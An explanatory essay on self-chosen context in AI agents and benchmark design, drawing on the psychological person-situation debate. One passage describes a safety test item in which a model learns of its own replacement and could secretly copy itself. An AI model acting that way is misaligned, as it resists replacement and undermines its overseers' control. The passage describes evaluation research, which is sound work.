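# How AI agents' choice of their own context affects their behaviour and what benchmarks can show about it

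## What an agent chooses and what a test fixes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act, read the result and act again. Many coding, research and customer-service assistants now work this way. Much of what an agent reads during a job depends on what it did earlier, such as which files it opened, which tools it called and which colleague it asked a question. Developers judge agents largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and the people who build a benchmark decide beforehand much of what an agent can read in it. It is therefore unclear how far an agent's behaviour depends on its own choices of what to read, and how much of that dependence a benchmark can measure.

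### A budget check, step by step

A language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context is everything in its input when it produces the next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses "context" in the same sense and describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

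On its own, a model can only write. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions its output calls for, and manages what stays in the context. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

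A recorded run in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) shows how such work begins. In the first of its 31 calls, the agent used a file tool to list the top folder and got five folder names, including "Analysis" and "Received From Client". In the second, it listed two levels of folders with file names, and the results included spreadsheets marked "REVISED" and "CORRECTED". At that point the agent had a list of files it could read but had not read any of them.

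In an invented run, a user asks an agent to check a department's budget. The agent lists the shared folder and gets forty file names. It opens last year's accounts and the current draft, finds that travel costs have doubled, and asks a second agent, which handles purchasing, why. The second agent replies that a supplier raised its prices, and the first writes a report that flags travel as a risk. On another day, the same agent might have opened the draft and the minutes of the last board meeting, found that the board had approved the increase, and reported no problems.

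| Part of the context | Who wrote it | Whose action put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Request to check the budget | User | User |
| General instructions, tool descriptions | Developers | Harness |
| Forty file names | Staff of the department | Agent, by listing the folder |
| Text of two files | Staff of the department | Agent, by opening them |
| Explanation of the travel costs | Colleague agent | Agent, by asking |
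| The agent's own calls and draft report | Agent | Agent |

The full record of a run, with every action and every result, is its trajectory.

Self-chosen context is the part of the context that is there because of the agent's own earlier actions. In the budget run, this is the last four rows of the table. An item is self-chosen if it would not have reached the model had the agent acted differently while the user, the harness and the folder stayed the same. The accounts count as self-chosen even though the finance staff wrote them, because the model would not have received them if the agent had opened something else. "Choice" here means that the model's output determined which of several possible actions the harness carried out, and does not imply wishes or deliberation.

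In symbols, let $c_0$ be what the user and the harness supply at the start, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$, and $r_t$ the result of that action. In the simplest case, where the harness deletes nothing and nobody interrupts, the context before step $t$ is

$$(c_0, a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

Only $c_0$ is independent of what the agent does. As a run goes on, $c_0$ makes up a shrinking share of the whole.

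The menu is the set of files, tools, partners or tasks from which the agent can choose. In the budget run, the menu had forty files and the agent chose two, one of 780 possible pairs. Someone other than the agent usually draws up the menu. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated organisation, ownership, role permissions, sharing rules and confidentiality classes determine which company documents an agent can see at all. *GraphForge* (2026), which builds workspaces for training agents, designs the menu more deliberately, giving each file a role that the working agent never sees: core files drive the main computation, supporting files give policy or background, "confusers" look plausible but do not apply, and ambient files add realistic clutter.

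A menu of options can influence an agent's choice before the agent opens anything. Anthropic gives the example of a file called test_utils.py, whose likely purpose depends on whether it sits in a folder of tests or among the core program files. Studies of what agents read have to distinguish seeing a file's name from reading the file.

### Five settings, from least to most freedom

In a test that consists of a single fixed question, the designer writes the context, and the agent chooses none of it except any reasoning text it produces before answering. Many tests of AI safety have this form. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls them questionnaire-style assessments and compares one item with the raw input of an agent at work. In the questionnaire item, the model reads that it has come across an email about its own replacement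 and could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it will. The agent's input contains lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a folder listing and a cheerful email about tomorrow's model update. Nothing in it spells out that the update concerns the agent or that copying is an option. The questionnaire's designer has already picked out what matters, whereas an agent that had to read the raw input itself might never consider whether to copy itself.

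Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to questionnaires are unlikely to represent what agents do, because answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent in inputs, available outputs, continued interaction and internal processing. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. Continued interaction matters most here, because it makes the later state of both the agent and its environment depend on earlier steps.

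A recorded conversation gives the model more to read but no more control over what it reads. The test designer supplies the earlier turns, including those attributed to the assistant, and the model writes the next one. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes such material as static because it stays the same between runs. Some of the recorded dialogues in the survey exceed 600 turns, so even a long context that looks like a record of an agent's decisions may not be one the agent chose.

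Agents still choose what to read when a test gives them a small prepared folder. In the benchmark GDPval, the experts who wrote each task also picked its reference files, and FORTE, a set of office tasks from 15 professions, likewise supplies input files. For *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) had two industry experts assemble folders of this kind for eight tasks at a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. The folders held between seven and eleven items, with a median of nine. The three agents in the study, built on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read enough evidence for a given scoring criterion only 90.4% of the time. Hua and Lian counted evidence as read only if the tool had returned the relevant content, so a file name in a listing did not count.

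The same study also ran the tasks in a large workplace, where Hua and Lian fixed the version of the company's records, the date and the employee's seat (the job and permissions that the agent takes over) before introducing the task. Two of the six seats gave access to 775 files each, and the experts' folders for the corresponding tasks contained about 1% of those files. Agents read files and records 28.6 times per run, against 15.2 times in the small folders, and they reached sufficient evidence for 72.8% of criteria, down from 90.4%. Since task and harness settings stayed the same, the drop shows how having more material to choose from affects what agents find. It does not show how a different choice from the same material would have changed the result. The number of files is also not a direct measure of freedom, because although 775 files allow 299,925 different pairs and nine files allow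 36, names and folders make most of those pairs unlikely.

Several benchmarks give agents more than a small folder but less than a full workplace. According to *StagedWorkspace* (2026), OfficeQA has agents answer numerical questions from a shared library of about 697 PDF documents, and APEX-Agents gives them project folders to search.

When a test uses the live internet, nobody can list everything the agent might read. BrowseComp, which Anthropic cites as an example, asks agents to find obscure facts on the open web, where the answers are hard to find but easy to check. The designer still controls the questions and the scoring, but pages change and disappear, so the material available to the agent may differ between two runs a month apart. The agent has more freedom in such a test, but its results are harder to compare.

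### Cases that strain the definition

Automatic retrieval is the most common complication. Many applications search a document store before the model runs and paste the best matches into its context. Those passages are self-chosen if the agent wrote the search query, but not if the search used only the user's request, because then they would have been there whatever the agent did. Anthropic contrasts retrieval in advance with "just in time" loading, where the agent keeps only file paths or links and fetches the contents when it needs them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, combines the two. The harness loads a file of project instructions at the start, and the agent searches for the rest.

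Some context is only partly the agent's choice. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts context by whether the model, a human or the agent software decides to load it. Its examples include rules that the software loads once the agent has opened a file of a certain type. Such a rule would not have been loaded if the agent had not opened the file, so it counts as self-chosen under the counterfactual test. But the agent did not ask for the rule and may have had no sign that it existed. It is better to keep the definition causal and record such side effects separately from context the agent sought out.

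The agent does not choose a tool list that the harness loads into its context, although the list may well affect what happens next. Anthropic reports that overlapping tools are a common cause of failure because it becomes unclear which one to use. The agent does choose which tools to call, so the calls and their results are self-chosen context. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish selecting a tool from a given set of candidates from retrieving one from a large repository. When there are too many tools to list and the agent searches a repository instead, it determines which tool descriptions it reads, so those descriptions are also part of its self-chosen context.

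A user's reply to an agent's question counts as self-chosen context, because the agent prompted the reply and set its topic. But the user decides what the reply says, so a difference between two runs may come from the question or from the person answering it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests testing whether an agent given an underspecified request asks for clarification instead of guessing. The benchmark τ-bench allows for such questions by having a second model play the customer. A recorded conversation doesn't, because its next line stays the same whatever the model asks.

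Finally, a prompt can almost dictate the choice. If the user writes "open the draft budget and give me the total", the draft still enters the context through the agent's action. But if every agent opens it on every run, that choice cannot explain any difference in behaviour. The argument therefore depends on how much choices vary, between models or between repeated runs, when the prompt and the menu of options stay the same. Scoring rules can also reduce this variation. An illustrative refund task in Anthropic's guide to evaluations requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. The guide also advises making everything the grader checks clear in the task description. A designer who followed that advice strictly would come close to writing the agent's choices into the prompt.

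### Why "fixed context" is a matter of degree

Most agent benchmarks fix what context is available but let the agent choose what to use from it. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, gives the agent a reported bug in a public software project and checks the repair by running the project's tests. The designer chose the project and the bug, but the agent decides which source files to open. WebArena does something similar with simulated websites, and OSWorld with a whole operating system. The term "fixed-context benchmark" fits best where the designer supplies the full context, as in a questionnaire, and more loosely where the designer has limited the available context to what the task needs.

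Benchmark designers often don't state how much material they have cut. Hua and Lian observe that most benchmarks treat the selection of materials as preprocessing, although it is a design decision that designers could report and test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists reliability, scaffold design and test environment configuration as extra considerations for agents, but leaves their detailed treatment to other guidance.

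A benchmark may also let an agent make a choice without recording it. If the grader checks only the final state, two agents that open different files and arrive at the same correct total get the same mark. A benchmark can also penalise a choice that helps the customer. Anthropic reports that in a booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that led to a better result for the customer. The test as written counted this as a failure.

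None of this makes a fixed menu a defect in itself, since agents that face different menus are hard to compare. Whether it misleads depends on three questions of fact:

- Does an agent's behaviour depend on what it chose? In the budget case, would the report have been different had the agent opened the board minutes?
- Do agents choose differently from the same menu, either one model from another or one model from run to run?
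- Do benchmarks miss the differences in behaviour that result?

The case against benchmarks holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If the report would change with the files but every agent opened the same two, a test that supplied those two would lose very little. If agents opened different files but wrote the same report, the difference in files would be harmless. To answer the questions, one has to separate the share of a difference in behaviour that comes from being in different contexts (the selection part) from the share that comes from acting differently in the same context (the response part). One then has to ask about validity, which is how far a benchmark score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

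## How much of human behaviour persons and situations explain

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people. If one employee hands in every report on time and another rarely does, the reason may lie in the employees or in their jobs. For more than two decades after 1968, personality psychologists disagreed about how much of people's behaviour can be explained by traits, which are broad dispositions, such as conscientiousness or sociability, that show in many kinds of situation. This became known as the person-situation debate.

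### Mischel's claim

Walter Mischel started the debate with his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, a review of earlier research. In a passage quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009), he coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between trait scores from questionnaires and behaviour measured in some other way. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures have no linear relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) that the two measures have in common, which is 9% for a correlation of .30.

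Mischel also reviewed studies that correlated people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another, including Hartshorne and May's 1928 work on the moral character of schoolchildren. If talkativeness is a broad trait, the most talkative people at a party should also be the most talkative in a seminar, even if everyone talks less there. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, puts the correlations in those studies at no more than about .3 to .4, so people's ranking changed a good deal from one situation to the next.

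Mischel's claim was narrower than its reputation. He allowed that intelligence might be an exception, and his coefficient did not cover correlations between questionnaires, which he acknowledged are often much higher. A correlation of .30 also does not show that traits don't exist, since it would be zero if people did not differ in any lasting way. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) says it is widely accepted that correlations across situations are typically low but above zero. Psychologists disagreed about how to interpret them.

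### Averaging over occasions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Someone who is usually punctual may miss a train, for example. If a researcher averages many acts, such accidents tend to cancel out and the lasting differences between people remain.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used since the start of the twentieth century, gives the size of this effect. Suppose that behaviour on each occasion is the sum of a stable part, which belongs to the person, and an occasion part, which changes every time. Let the total variance be 1. If two single occasions correlate at .30, the stable part has a variance of .30 and the occasion part has the remaining .70. Averaging ten occasions leaves the stable part as it was but divides the variance of the occasion part by ten, to .07. Two such averages then correlate at

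$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.07}\approx 0.81.$$

For any number of occasions $k$ and any single-occasion correlation $r$, the formula is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If behaviour on single occasions correlates at $r=.30$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .46 for the average of two occasions, .68 for five and .90 for twenty. The formula assumes that all pairs of occasions correlate equally and that the parts of behaviour specific to each occasion are independent.

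Averaging helps much less with predicting the next single act. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten occasions correlates with one new occasion at only .49, and an unlimited number of past observations would raise this to at most .55. Mischel's figure therefore still holds for single acts, and Epstein's reply shows that it is compatible with large, stable differences in people's average behaviour.

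In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of his textbook for W. W. Norton, Funder argues that trait words mostly describe how someone acts over the long run. Anyone choosing a roommate or an employee wants to know this more than what the person will do at one particular time and place. But when the aim is to predict a single consequential act, the low correlation between traits and single acts is a real limit.

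### Are situations more powerful?

The variance in behaviour that a trait leaves unexplained may come from the situation, but it may also come from other traits, from a particular combination of person and situation, or from measurement error. So even if traits explain little, it does not follow that situations explain the rest, though many readers of Mischel drew that conclusion.

Funder and Daniel Ozer tested the conclusion in 1983 by converting the results of some of the best-known experiments in social psychology into correlations. In one experiment, people in a hurry were less likely to help someone in distress (−.39). In another, people helped less when more bystanders were present (−.38). People also changed their attitudes less when the incentive was larger (−.36). In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed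 were electric shocks. Participants obeyed more when the victim was more isolated from them (.42) and when the experimenter was closer (.36). All five effects are about as large as the upper limit that critics had set for traits.

These experiments were famous partly because their effects were striking. Funder's textbook also cites a broad review by Richard and colleagues (2003), who found that the typical effect of the situation in a social psychology experiment corresponds to a correlation of .21, with a standard deviation of .15.

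Funder and Ozer's figures show that it is inconsistent to call a correlation of .40 negligible for a trait but impressive for a situation. The comparison doesn't prove that persons and situations matter equally, because both kinds of effect depend on what a study compares. The size of an experimental effect depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the conditions. For example, a person who is an hour late may behave differently from one who is five minutes late. The size of a trait correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ.

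A correlation of .40 also has some practical use. If half of a group will succeed at a training course, chance would give 50% correct predictions, while a measure that correlates .40 with success would give about 70%. Funder adds, citing Ahadi and Diener (1989), that .40 may be close to the highest correlation one can expect when behaviour has several causes. If six independent causes of equal weight fully determined a behaviour, each would correlate with it at about .41.

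### When the effect of a situation depends on the person

So far, persons and situations have appeared as separate causes whose effects add up. In statistics, an interaction is the part of the result that such adding leaves over. Suppose that two people rate their anxiety from 0 to 10 in two situations:

| | Giving a speech | Receiving a police summons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 |
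| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Ana is slightly more anxious than Ben on average, and the speech is slightly more frightening than the summons, but these differences don't explain why Ana is so much more anxious before a speech. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) gives the usual formula for the part they leave unexplained. It subtracts the person's average and the situation's average from the person's score in the situation, then adds the overall average. For Ana and the speech, this is $8-6-6+5.5=1.5$, so her anxiety is 1.5 points higher than the averages predict. The other three cells also differ from their predictions by 1.5 points, up or down.

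Squaring the effects and adding them over the four cells gives 1 for persons, 1 for situations and 9 for the interaction. The interaction accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the variation in the table. Some of the interaction could be chance, because each cell has only one rating. A researcher has to measure the same people in the same situations again to find out whether Ana's pattern returns.

Kenneth Bowers's 1973 critique of situationism, the view that behaviour depends mainly on the situation, made the interaction between person and situation central to the debate. He argued that situationism's assumptions had led its supporters to pay too little attention to the person, and he proposed an interactionist account to replace both situationism and trait theory. In the studies he reviewed, the interaction had a larger effect on average than either the person or the situation alone.

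Norman Endler and J. McV. Hunt had obtained the same ordering in the 1960s with a questionnaire about anxiety in specific situations, such as setting off on a long car journey. Later researchers used designs in which the "situation" is another person, so that every member of a group rates or works with every other member. The results that Lakey collects vary widely:

| Measure | Persons | Situations | Interaction |
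|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety in the presence of other group members | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Five broad traits, Dutch and Italian students | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
| How supportive other people seem | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| How far group members seem to be leaders | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Video game with a partner, objective score | 63% | none | 35% |
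| Video game with a partner, self-rating | 23% | none | 74% |

In the leadership row, "persons" are the group members who give the ratings and "situations" are the members they rate. The interaction has the largest share in some rows, persons in one and situations in another. Results differ even for the same video game, depending on whether the researchers used the players' scores or the players' opinions of how they had done. In the first row, the three shares add up to only 32%, so they leave most of the variation in anxiety unexplained.

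Such shares also depend on which persons and situations a researcher includes. Suppose that, in the invented example, a quiet evening at home replaces the police summons, and that Ana rates her anxiety there at 2 and Ben at 0. Their ratings for the speech stay at 8 and 4. Situations now account for 71% of the variation, persons for 26% and the interaction for 3%. The interaction share has fallen from 82% to 3% because one of the two situations is different, even though Ana and Ben have not changed.

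The shares of variance that a study assigns to persons and situations depend on how much its people and situations differ, which makes it hard to read Bowers's result as a fact about human nature. A study of similar people in very different situations, for example, will tend to give situations a large share. Funder says that using the method to decide whether persons or situations are more powerful is a misuse of it. A large and repeatable interaction does show that the people in a study reacted differently to its situations, so neither their average trait levels nor the average effects of the situations would describe their behaviour well.

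### Situations that leave little room for differences

Personality also affects behaviour more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red traffic light, whether they are daring or cautious. At a yellow light, the right action is less clear, so daring drivers are more likely to speed up and cautious ones to brake. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation and the yellow light a weak one.

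In Mischel's 1973 account, a situation is strong to the extent that everyone understands it the same way, expects the same behaviour to be appropriate, and has enough incentive and skill to behave that way. Later work on jobs distinguishes four aspects of strength: how clear the requirements are, how consistent they are with each other, how much outside forces limit a worker's freedom, and how serious the consequences of an action are.

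When people behave alike in a strong situation, this is poor evidence that they would behave alike in a weak one. Suppose that 99% of cautious drivers and 98% of daring ones stop at red lights, while 80% of cautious drivers and 40% of daring ones stop at yellow lights. A researcher who watched only red lights would find a difference of one percentage point and might conclude that daringness hardly affects driving, even though the same drivers differ by 40 points at yellow lights.

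Research on work gives the situational strength hypothesis some support. A 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found that conscientiousness predicts job performance better in occupations that give workers more latitude. But the pattern does not hold for every trait and behaviour. Maaß and Ziegler (2017) found that strong cues did not weaken the link between narcissism and self-promotion. Cooper and Withey complained in 2009 that psychologists too often assumed the hypothesis was true without testing it. It is safest to check the effect of situational strength for each trait and each type of situation.

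### Stable patterns of "if this, then that"

Averaging a person's behaviour across situations treats the variation between situations as noise. Mischel and Shoda objected that some of this variation may be a stable feature of the person. For example, one child may be aggressive when an adult tells him off but friendly towards other children, while another shows the reverse pattern. The two could have the same average aggression score despite this difference.

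Their evidence came from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers recorded the children's behaviour over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. They noted what each child did in five kinds of situation:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened them
- an adult warned them
- an adult punished them by excluding them from an activity for a time
- another child approached them in a friendly way
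- an adult praised them

The researchers first compared each child with the average for the same situation. This removed the effects that situations have on nearly everyone, such as making them more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then split the observations of each child into two sets and correlated the child's pattern across the five situations in one set with the pattern in the other. If people differ only in their average level, with random variation around it, these correlations should average zero.

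The correlations averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk, and all four were statistically significant. They varied considerably between children. One child, who was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, had a correlation of .89. Another, who was most aggressive when a child made a friendly approach, had .49. In the three unpleasant situations alone, the patterns were about as stable for verbal aggression (.48) and compliance (.45), but the correlations for whining (.08) and helpful talk (.20) were no longer significant.

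The five-situation comparison excludes physical aggression because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, which left too little difference between children in that situation to correlate.

A study of 63 students at Carleton College may explain why many people feel more consistent than the correlations suggest. Mischel and Philip Peake observed how conscientiously the students behaved in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across these situations than the others. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, they found that the way these students' conscientiousness varied between situations was stable, with a correlation of nearly .5, while the other students' patterns had almost no stability. The students who considered themselves consistent may have been right,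 because the usual measure does not capture this kind of stability. Mischel later wrote that researchers had for years been "looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality.

Funder accepts that the patterns exist but doubts how much they add. He cites Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008), who found a stability of around .80 for general dispositions but only about .30 for individual patterns. Part of the gap is statistical, because a pattern is what remains after subtracting general tendencies, and such remainders are hard to measure reliably. Funder also warns against endlessly splitting traits into narrower ones. If Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home decides about money but not about dinner, each added detail makes the description more accurate but less explanatory. Saying that she dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings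 is circular. He wants evidence of where such patterns come from and what they predict, as already exists for broad traits.

The camp study shows that averages leave out real information about how children react, but it does not show that if-then patterns predict behaviour better than averages do, or that a pattern found in five situations at a camp would continue at school.

### Traits as distributions of momentary behaviour

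William Fleeson approached the problem in 2001 by measuring people's behaviour many times in daily life. In studies of this kind, participants carry a small device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each person's ratings form a distribution for each trait, showing how often they acted at each level.

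Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than average behaviour differed between people. A person's behaviour varied about as much as emotions do, although most people think of emotions as passing and traits as permanent. Yet each person's average hardly changed, and people's averages in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another.

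A weak relation between moments and a strong one between weeks can come from the same data, because averages correlate more strongly than single reports. If two single reports correlate at .30, averages of twenty reports correlate at .90. Fleeson concluded that the situationists had been right about single moments and the trait theorists about long-run tendencies.

How much of the variation lies within persons depends on the sample and the measure. A 2007 study by Fleeson found 62% to 93%. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports lower figures, of 45% to 69% for behaviours and 33% to 46% for experiences. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), 42% to 52% of the variation in the five traits lay within persons. A large part of the variation lies within persons in all three studies, but the claim that people vary more from themselves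 than from each other holds in only some of them.

Not all of this variation is a reaction to situations. Careless ratings and mood changes unrelated to the surroundings also count as variation within the person. How much someone varies is fairly stable, though less so than their average. Among the older adults, the averages for three of the traits correlated at .93 to .96 between weeks, and the amount of variation at .67 to .82.

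Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, identify a more basic limit of the earlier daily-life studies, which relied on self-reports and on whatever situations people happened to be in. An accountant who acts conscientiously every week may be a conscientious person, or may have a job that demands such behaviour of anyone. The weekly averages would be almost identical in both cases. The two explanations are even harder to separate if conscientious people are more likely to become accountants.

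## How people choose and change their situations

An experimenter can separate the effect of an accountant's personality from the effect of the job by choosing at random who keeps accounts. If a random half of a group keeps accounts for a morning while the other half plays cards, conscientious people will be about equally common in both halves, so any difference in orderliness beyond chance comes from the tasks. But the experiment also removes people's choice of whether to keep accounts, which they have outside it.

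In his 1973 case for interactionism, Bowers argued that a person's situations depend on the person as much as the person's behaviour depends on the situation. Paul Wachtel raised a similar objection that year in an article on the "implacable experimenter", who treats every participant the same way whatever the participant does. In everyday life, by contrast, people often choose their situations, and other people react to what they do.

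Emmons, Diener and Larsen (1985) write in *Choice of Situations and Congruence Models of Interactionism* that a person's traits help to determine whether the person enters a situation, and then how the person behaves in it. An experiment that assigns situations measures only the second effect. Walter Mischel suggested in 1977 that the first might matter more, and that some of the most striking differences between people may be in the conditions they select and create for themselves.

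### Two meanings of "interaction"

The interaction in the example of Ana and Ben was statistical: person and situation affected behaviour, but not the reverse. Bowers's point requires a second meaning of "interaction", in which behaviour also changes the situation. Dan Olweus was among the psychologists who warned in the 1970s that the field was using the word for different things. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls the first kind mechanistic or statistical interaction and the second dynamic or reciprocal interaction.

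The difference is easy to write down. Let $P$ be the person, $S_t$ the situation at time $t$, $B_t$ the behaviour in it, and $E_t$ everything that happens independently of the person. Then

$$B_t=f(P,S_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=g(S_t,B_t,E_t).$$

Research on statistical interaction examines only the form of $f$ in the first equation. Dynamic interaction adds the second equation, in which current behaviour helps to produce later situations. In 1976, Norman Endler and David Magnusson made this feedback the first of their four postulates of modern interactionism. The second was that the individual is an intentional, active agent in the process.

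Donald Peterson's study of married couples, which Krahé describes, is an example of this loop. At the end of each day, both partners wrote separate accounts of their most important interaction. Peterson then broke these accounts down into cycles of one partner's action and the other's reaction. When one partner made a request about a task, the other usually cooperated if the request assumed shared effort, such as "Let's get this job of ours done," and usually refused if it left them all or most of the work. After a refusal, the first partner had to deal with both the task and an argument they had helped to cause.

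According to Krahé, the dynamic meaning mattered more in interactionist theory, but the great majority of studies measured the statistical one because researchers had few methods for following a continuous exchange between person and situation. Such an exchange is easier to study in AI agents because the trajectory records each step in order. The two equations describe an agent's run almost literally, with the context as $S_t$ and the next action as $B_t$.

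### Selection, evocation and manipulation

David Buss proposed in 1987 that psychologists should study how people and situations become linked in everyday life, instead of dividing variance between them. He named three ways this happens.

In selection, a person enters some situations and not others. A student who likes company goes to a party on Friday while her flatmate stays in with a book. An agent checking a budget does something comparable when it opens the minutes of the board meeting but not last year's accounts. Both files were available, but only the minutes became part of its context.

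Buss used "evocation" for the responses a person unintentionally draws from other people. Someone with a curt manner gets curt answers, and may conclude that his colleagues are unfriendly without noticing his own part in it. Suppose the budget agent's question about travel costs reads like an accusation. The purchasing agent might reply only that all spending complied with policy, and leave out the supplier's price rise. The budget agent would then have less information for its report than if it had asked a neutral question.

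Manipulation, in Buss's sense, is a deliberate attempt to change a situation one is already in, and it need not involve deceit. For example, a guest who can't hear her friends turns the music down. An agent might rewrite the shared document that lists the budget's assumptions, then read its own wording an hour later. Every colleague who opens the document will also read the new version, so the change can affect more than the agent's own context.

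Buss distinguishes evocation from manipulation by whether the person intended the effect. Intention is often unclear in people and even harder to establish for an agent, so for agents it is more practical to record whether an action changed which existing material the agent read, how another party responded, or the material itself.

Evocation need not be a general quality of a person. In 1983 Miller and colleagues measured how much people disclosed about themselves to a variety of partners. Krahé reports how the variance divided:

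| Source of differences in self-disclosure | Less intimate topics | Highly intimate topics |
|---|---|---|
| How open the speaker is with everyone | 39% | 14% |
| How much the listener draws out of everyone | 1% | 1% |
| The particular pair, including measurement error | 60% | 86% |

If some people were good at getting anyone to open up, the percentage in the second row would be large. It is 1%, which suggests that this sample contained hardly any such people. Listeners may still have had a large effect on how much particular speakers opened up, but that effect would be counted in the third row, where the study could not separate it from error.

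### Situations that match a person who did not choose them

A person's surroundings can fit them even if they did nothing to bring that about. Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney allowed for this in their 1983 theory of how people's genes come to be associated with their environments. They distinguished three kinds of effect.

A passive effect arises because parents usually provide both a child's genes and home. Musical parents may pass on some aptitude and also own a piano, so a child with musical aptitude is more likely to have a piano at home without having done anything to get one. An evocative effect arises when others respond to the child's characteristics, as when a cheerful baby gets more smiles than a fretful one. In an active effect, which Scarr and McCartney also called niche-picking, the child seeks out surroundings that suit them, such as a choir.

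They expected passive effects to dominate in infancy, when children depend on what their parents provide, and to fade as children gain freedom outside the home, while active effects grow. This shift would help explain how identical twins who grew up apart can end up alike, since each may have looked for similar surroundings. It also implies that siblings with different genes should grow less alike once they can choose their own surroundings.

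The evocative and active effects overlap with Buss's evocation and selection, but his scheme doesn't include the passive effect. Agents have a close counterpart to the passive effect because the same company can make both a model and its harness, as Anthropic does with the Claude models and Claude Code. If someone compares two companies' models, each in its maker's harness, the contexts will differ along with the models even if neither agent has chosen anything. So a match between an agent and its context doesn't by itself show that the agent produced the match.

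### What studies of everyday choice found

Much of the early research on choosing situations came from Mark Snyder and his colleagues, who studied self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to what seems appropriate in a social setting. In 1982 Snyder and Steven Gangestad asked people whether they would enter a social situation that called for outgoing behaviour. High self-monitors were more willing when it was clear what behaviour was expected, while for low self-monitors it mattered more whether they were outgoing themselves. When asked how unattractive situations would have to change, high self-monitors tended to make them clearer, and low self-monitors tended to make them fit their own dispositions better. These were stated preferences, however, and people may not do what they say they would.

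*Person × Situation Interactions* (Diener, Larsen and Emmons, 1984) used reports from daily life instead. Its 42 participants recorded their mood and activity at randomly chosen moments, about 84 times each, for a total of 3,512 reports. Extraverts spent more of their recreation time with other people, and participants with a strong need for order spent more time in familiar situations. But several other traits had no clear relation to the situations people were in. Participants also did not spend more time in settings where they felt better, or less time in settings where they felt worse.

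The weak results are partly due to the small sample. Each participant gave many reports, which show fairly reliably how that person spent their time, but any correlation between a trait and time use rests on only 42 people. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about .30 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

Unexpectedly, people with a high need for affiliation, who value friendship and belonging, spent less time in social situations. The researchers suspected that "social" was too broad a category, since some people look for lively parties and others for a quiet evening with close friends. In their next study, Emmons and colleagues therefore gave 109 students at the University of Illinois a list of 36 specific leisure activities, from telephoning friends to visiting museums, and asked how often they had done each in the past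 month. The students also filled in personality questionnaires, kept count of the social and sports events they attended over two weeks, and estimated how they had divided their time between work and recreation. To avoid measuring the same thing twice, the researchers removed 12 questionnaire items that overlapped with the list of activities.

| Trait | Number of social events | Share of time working | Share of time on recreation |
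|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | .48 | −.17 | .32 |
| Extraversion | .44 | −.13 | .33 |
| Impulsivity | .44 | −.42 | .52 |
| Need for affiliation | .25 | .01 | .07 |
| Need for achievement | −.27 | .47 | −.50 |
| Dominance | .05 | .22 | −.07 |

Need for affiliation now had the expected sign. This may be because the activities were more specific, but the method had also changed, from reports at random moments to a questionnaire about the past month.

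Where the students studied also fitted their personalities. Extraverts tended to work in the library (.34) and avoid working at home (−.21), and they were happier in the library. Students with a high need for achievement more often worked at home (.28). Someone who observed students only in the library would therefore see a larger share of extraverts than usual, and might think that libraries make people sociable.

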